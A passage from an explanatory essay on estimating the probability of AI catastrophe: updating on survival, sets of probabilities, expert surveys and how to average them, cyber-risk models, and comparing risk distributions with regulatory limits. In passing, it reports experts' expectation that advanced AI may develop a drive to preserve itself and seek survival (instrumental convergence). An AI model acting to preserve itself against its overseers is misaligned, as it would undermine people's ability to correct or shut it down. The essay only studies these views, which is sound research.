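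Survival is harder to interpret as evidence. Suppose the 20 releases in the earlier example, which shared an unknown risk of either 0.1% or 9.9% each, have all passed without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 98% at the lower risk and 12% at the higher one. Starting from equal credences, ordinary updating raises the credence in the lower risk to 89% and cuts the estimated risk of the next release from 5% to 1.2%.

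But if a catastrophe would have killed everyone, anyone who looks back at the record will find no catastrophe in it. Some people conclude that the record is no evidence at all. Others reply that the forecasters were alive before the first release and might not have survived, so they learn something from surviving, just as a soldier does by crossing a field that may be mined. This reply is convincing for people who watched the releases happen, but much weaker for dangers that would have prevented observers from ever existing. For instance, the fact that humans had time to evolve is only weak evidence that giant asteroid impacts are rare, because any species able to ask the question must have had time to evolve.

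Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking at near misses and smaller accidents, which people survive and can count. If the risk were 9.9% per release, 20 releases would probably have produced some alarming incidents, even if none caused a catastrophe.

### Collapsing at each decision

A strict Bayesian can accept everything in these examples. They keep a joint distribution over the possible states of the world, the evidence each would produce and the outcomes of each act. When a decision is due, they calculate the mean risk given the evidence so far and act on that mean. Afterwards they go back to the full distribution.

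Someone might have 5% credence in a view on which catastrophe is almost certain, 70% in a view that puts the risk at 1%, and 25% in a view on which it is practically zero. Their overall estimate is then 5.7%. If they learn that society's defences are weaker than they thought, they may raise the second view's figure from 1% to 2%, which raises the overall estimate only to 6.4%. If they instead learn something that rules out the first view, the overall estimate drops from 5.7% to 0.7%. Nobody could work out either effect from the 5.7% alone.

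Plans based on a joint distribution also stay good as evidence arrives. A plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible finding, weighted by how likely the finding is. The best plan therefore contains the best act for every finding, so the planner has no reason to depart from it when a finding comes in, unless something unforeseen happens.

The drawback is that this requires many probabilities. The person has to say how likely each view is and how likely each test result would be under each view. People who think the evidence can't support one precise probability of catastrophe are unlikely to accept a method that needs dozens of precise probabilities.

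### Sets that widen and plans that reverse

People who use sets of probabilities instead can update every member of the set by Bayes's rule. This sometimes has a strange effect called dilation, in which the set becomes wider whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose a regulator thinks the probability that a system is safe lies between 10% and 80%. An auditor who knows whether it is safe tosses a fair coin out of the regulator's sight. The auditor reports the truth if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. The regulator's probability for heads is exactly 50%.

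- If the auditor reports "safe", the coin landed heads only if the system is safe. The probability of heads is now between 10% and 80%.
- If the auditor reports "dangerous", the coin landed heads only if the system is dangerous. The probability of heads is now between 20% and 90%.

The regulator has learned nothing about the system and seems to know less about the coin. They could have predicted this before hearing the report, which raises the question of why they didn't hold the wider range from the start. A Bayesian who was 45% sure the system was safe would move from 50% on the coin to either 45% or 55%, and these average to 50%.

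Defenders of sets reply that the widening is correct. The report connects the coin to a question about which the regulator knows very little, so 50% no longer describes what the regulator knows about the coin. They can add that ordinary distributions sometimes widen too. After one failure, the standard deviation of the distribution with settings of 1 and 19 rises from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points. But a Bayesian's variance cannot rise on every possible result, because on average evidence leaves it the same or lower.

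The more practical problem is that a person with a set of probabilities may abandon a plan they made earlier. For example, Ellsberg's urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. A bettor who follows the worst-case rule would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Now suppose somebody draws a ball and will announce whether it is yellow before the bettor chooses. If it is yellow, the bettor wins $10 either way. If it isn't, the bettor chooses between black and red. At the start, the bettor plans to choose red, because they prefer "red or yellow".

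Then they hear that the ball isn't yellow. The chance that it is black now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is red between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case rule now favours black, so they switch, even though they had already planned for this news. A government might likewise promise to respond to a test result in a certain way, then respond differently when it gets that result.

They could stick to the original plan. This avoids the reversal, but they must then choose red when their own rule, applied to what they now know, favours black. They could instead plan around their later choice. They would foresee ending up with "black or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of 1/3, when committing to "red or yellow" in advance would give them 2/3. They would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to hear the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had this kind of behaviour in mind when they objected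 that ambiguity-averse people may refuse free information.

Some economists avoid reversals by restricting which sets a person may hold. The set must pair every possible chance that the ball is yellow with every possible chance that it is black if it isn't yellow. For this urn, one of those pairs implies that every ball is black, which the person knows is false. Including that pair also makes them prefer "black or yellow" from the start, so they no longer make the choice that sets were supposed to explain.

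But planning for the worst case does not always lead to reversals. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who has a single prior probability that a technology is dangerous but does not know what a developer is learning privately or how far the developer's interests differ from society's. The regulator wants the best guarantee across these possibilities. People learn both as the technology grows and as time passes, and no one can reduce its scale once it has grown.

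The best policy is a speed limit, meaning a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control. A developer may still go more slowly to keep the option of stopping, and the mathematical argument shows that this cannot leave society worse off than if the developer had followed the regulator's path.

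Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would later want to replace the policy. The regulator might if the developer changed its behaviour to influence future rules, if evidence excluded the cases that had justified the original rule, or if the technology's growth removed the reason to enforce it. Among the policies with the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This result requires a precise probability that the technology is dangerous, so it does not help someone who has only a set of probabilities.

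## What surveys and risk models should report

A regulator who needs a probability of AI catastrophe, or a distribution over that probability, usually has to get it from other people. Experts give very different answers. As with Bates's survey, a curve plotted from those answers may show only how much the experts disagree, rather than a distribution over the risk.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

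Take two surveys with two respondents each. In the first, one person is sure that the risk is 5% and the other is sure that it is 15%. In the second, both people answer 10%, because each is evenly divided between 5% and 15%. An analyst who knew all this and trusted everyone equally would end up with the same distribution from either survey, half on 5% and half on 15%. Its variance comes from different places, though:

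Total variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance between people's means

In the first survey, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between two people who are each sure of their own estimate. They might settle it by comparing evidence, although neither sees any need for research. In the second survey, the two people agree but each is unsure, which gives them a good reason to investigate.

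The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows how widely people's estimates can differ. Among the 88 superforecasters (forecasters with very strong records), the highest probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, and some people answered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. The medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, don't show this spread.

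Some of the spread probably arises because people have trouble with small probabilities. The Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Answers that change by a factor of 1.5 million with the wording are poor evidence of what people believe, and even poorer evidence of the actual risk.

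Survey results also depend on who answers. At a summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction by 2100, but people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose that work.

### Why the experts disagree

The two groups that Lohn discusses, the concerned experts at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, come from a study the Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people for each group. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The study's summary gives slightly different figures, 20% and 0.12%, for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) explores the limits of that format.

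Part of the disagreement seems to concern timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Consistent with this, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 in the 2022 tournament was 200 times the superforecasters' median, but the ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. A survey that covers only one date can't distinguish people who expect a catastrophe later from people who don't expect one at all.

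*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, so his results contain no probabilities of catastrophe to average.

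Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". But correlated answers don't prove that there are two separate camps, since people spread evenly along a single scale would also give them.

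Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It may also be because people already worried about AI are the ones who read about it. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, their opinions hardly changed.

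Asking people whether they agree with statements about catastrophic risk reveals little about how likely they think a catastrophe is. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. Field also quotes a result from the largest survey of AI researchers, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. The 40% is a share of respondents, but readers can easily mistake it for the probability of a catastrophe.

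### Which average answers which question

Lohn's figures of 0.1% and 25% have an arithmetic mean of about 12.6% and a geometric mean of odds of about 1.8%. The median is also 12.6%, but only because the groups are the same size. If everyone in a group gave that group's figure, replacing a single person would have these effects:

| | 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 11 of each | 10 sceptics, 12 concerned |
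|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.4% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| Median | 0.1% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The Institute decided how many of each to recruit, so no average of the 22 answers can tell us what experts in general think.

The arithmetic mean is the right credence for someone who thinks one group has the right view of AI but has no idea which. The higher figure accounts for almost all of that mean, as it did with Aida and Bjorn.

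The geometric mean of odds suits a different case, in which everyone has seen much the same evidence but each person has misjudged its strength by some factor. It lets a tenfold overestimate of the odds cancel a tenfold underestimate. It also gives the same result whether an analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If both groups accept that a test result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, each should multiply its odds by four, and the pooled estimate is 6.8% in either order.

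With the arithmetic mean, pooling before updating gives 36.5%, while updating each group's estimate before pooling gives 28.8%. Supporters of the arithmetic mean can explain the gap. The concerned group thought the result more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it should also increase the concerned group's weight. With the adjusted weights, the second calculation also gives 36.5%.

The geometric method is also flawed, because its answer depends on how the survey divides up the possibilities. Suppose one expert gives an accidental catastrophe 1% and a deliberate one 9%, and another gives the reverse, so both put the total at 10%. If the analyst pools the three outcomes (accidental, deliberate and none) geometrically and rescales the results to add up to 100%, each kind of catastrophe gets 3.1% and the total is 6.25%. The arithmetic mean gives 10% whether or not the survey separates the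 two kinds.

The geometric mean of odds is also a problem in large surveys because it is so sensitive to low answers. One answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the others answer. In a group of 88, one person moving from one in a thousand to one in a trillion lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth, though probably nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high answers. If the same person moved from one in a thousand to 30%, the mean would rise by about a third of a percentage point, nearly as much as the superforecasters' median.

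Very high or very low answers have little effect on the median, so it describes what a typical respondent thinks well. But it isn't anybody's credence in a catastrophe, and it is a bad summary of a group that splits into two. A regulator who wants a probability to act on should start from the arithmetic mean unless there is reason to think the experts differ only by errors in weighing shared evidence. The survey's organisers can leave the choice of average open by asking each respondent for a range as well as a best guess, and by publishing every answer.

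### A model built from experts' ranges

Once experts have given ranges, an analyst can carry them through a staged calculation. An early attempt was a 2023 model of AI existential risk built in Analytica, a program for decision modelling. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took on a narrower subject with more data, the use of AI by criminals and governments in cyberattacks. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each one:

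Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, because the attacker must complete every step. Murray and colleagues first estimated all these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

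Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the changes, and nine accepted. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For every quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed one another's reasoning in a workshop and then answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers generated the estimates with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using descriptions of five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

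They combined the estimates with Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run uses one randomly chosen expert and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This avoids the mixing of different people's answers that lowered the mean in Bates's main simulation.

The method handles correlation between experts' answers better than correlation between one expert's uncertainties about different factors. An expert who fears that AI may be more useful to criminals than expected would presumably raise their estimates of several factors at once, but the test score is the only cause the factors share in the model.

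### What the spread revealed

In almost all cases, the distributions of annual loss grew wider as the assumed AI became more capable. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' upper tail also grew heavier, which makes sense because they were judging abilities that nobody had yet seen. The language model's estimates showed no such pattern, and its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Analysts who replace human experts with simulated ones may therefore miss much of the upper tail.

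Murray and colleagues also measured how much learning the true value of each factor would change the distribution of total loss. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so research on only one of them, such as the damage per attack, is unlikely to remove most of the uncertainty in these scenarios.

In two of the nine scenarios, the expected loss *fell* when attackers gained access to the best AI of October 2025. One reason was that the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other had to do with ranges. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve whose mean is:

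Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely damage is $2 million and the range runs from $1 million to $50 million, the mean is about $9.8 million. If the range narrows to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, although the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, so part of the apparent benefit came from giving less weight to bad outcomes.

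The same formula shows why best guesses are not enough. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that experts asked for an estimate tend to report the most likely value. For a quantity with a long upper tail, that value is below the mean, so multiplying best guesses will usually understate the expected loss.

They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The model leaves out improvements in defence, assumes attackers can get around AI developers' safeguards, and relies mostly on simulated experts. Its estimates for "current" AI are a year old. The method is more useful than the numbers because critics can identify which input they disagree with.

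### When the models themselves disagree

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the wider difficulties. Several people who worked on the cyber model, including Murray, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside review of that model. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, and Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified. Accounting for correlations takes a lot of work, because somebody has to estimate one for each pair of inputs, and five inputs have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building when the data are so thin, since the extra detail may give only a false impression of accuracy.

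Workshop participants favoured building several models with different structures. This handles structural uncertainty better than widening the ranges in one model. Where the models disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Two models could give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Agreement between models offers some reassurance, but less when the modellers have all consulted the same few experts or made the same omission.

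Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on the models likely to predict well. Forecasters can set those weights because they see every day whether it rained. For catastrophic AI risks there are no outcomes to learn from, so the weights would be one more expert judgment. A modeller should publish each model's result next to any average.

### Writing the scenarios first

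A model can include only the scenarios someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* proposes a routine for adding more. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running total, publishes it, and commissions another story. The total for each kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss.

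The precedent for the proposal is an exercise that the US government requires of insurers. They must estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. These details let an insurer look up which of its customers are in the path of the dust, which it couldn't do from a phrase such as "AI-enabled terrorism".

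*Dark Speculation* calculates how much expected loss an analyst misses by skipping this exercise. If a scenario has frequency λ and average loss ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the expected shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For a $50 billion disaster expected once a century, which the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of anyway, the shortfall is $400 million a year.

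The formula's doubtful assumption is that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the size of the loss but not its probability, so the exercise provides no evidence that underwriters can judge how likely such events are. A vivid story may also seem more probable than it is, which is one reason to keep the writers and underwriters apart, as the proposal recommends. The agency would also have to check for overlap, because including two stories about the same attack on a power grid would count its losses twice.

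### Comparing a distribution with a safety limit

Suppose a regulator bans the release of any AI system whose risk of causing a catastrophe is above 1%, and an analyst reports a system's risk as a distribution instead of a single number. The regulator could compare the limit with the distribution's mean, or with a high percentile such as the 95th, the value that the analyst is 95% sure the risk doesn't exceed.

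The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally uses the mean when it compares a reactor's calculated accident risk with its numerical guidelines. It designed the guidelines to be compared with means, and a mean taken over the whole distribution already reflects the upper tail. The Commission also examines the uncertainties more closely when a result is near a guideline, and it separately requires safety margins and several layers of protection.

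A high percentile sounds more cautious than a mean, but it isn't always:

| System | What the analyst believes about its risk | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known to be 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| B | 94% sure it is 0.1%, otherwise 10% | 0.7% | 10% |
| C | 96% sure it is 0.1%, otherwise 40% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

A regulator who uses the 95th percentile will reject B and approve C, although C is more than twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The 95th percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases are. For lognormal losses, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 220 times the median, and estimates of AI risk can easily be that uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the human experts' distribution was already above its 75th percentile.

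Recent work on AI thresholds has not settled which summary of an uncertain probability to compare with a limit. Murray and colleagues want regulators to define limits by expected harm, which is a mean, but add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount. Jackson and colleagues say enforcing a limit may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rougher or lower estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards. They also describe a 2026 proposal, which some of them helped to write, to define limits as measurable probabilities that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines the size of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That definition alone doesn't set the maximum acceptable probability of such an event, or specify which summary to compare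 with it.

"The chance that harm exceeds $1 billion" can also mean either the chance that expected annual harm exceeds that amount or the chance that actual losses in a year do. If a system is known to carry a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, its expected harm is exactly $500 million a year. The chance that its expected harm exceeds $1 billion is therefore zero, even though there is a 1% chance each year that its actual losses will. Murray and colleagues' published curves show uncertainty about expected harm, but a regulator worried about single disasters needs the distribution of actual losses.

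High percentiles are still useful for deciding what to do next. System B passes on its mean, but its 95th percentile is 10%, so a test that could confirm or rule out the bad case could be well worth a delay. If the regulator has to decide today and wants only to avoid a catastrophe, the mean is the figure to compare with the limit.

Neither figure accounts for scenarios the model leaves out. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A 95th percentile from such a model is an upper estimate only for the scenarios it includes, so the total risk could be higher. The analyst should state which scenarios are missing and make a separate allowance for them, even a rough one, before anyone compares the result with a limit.
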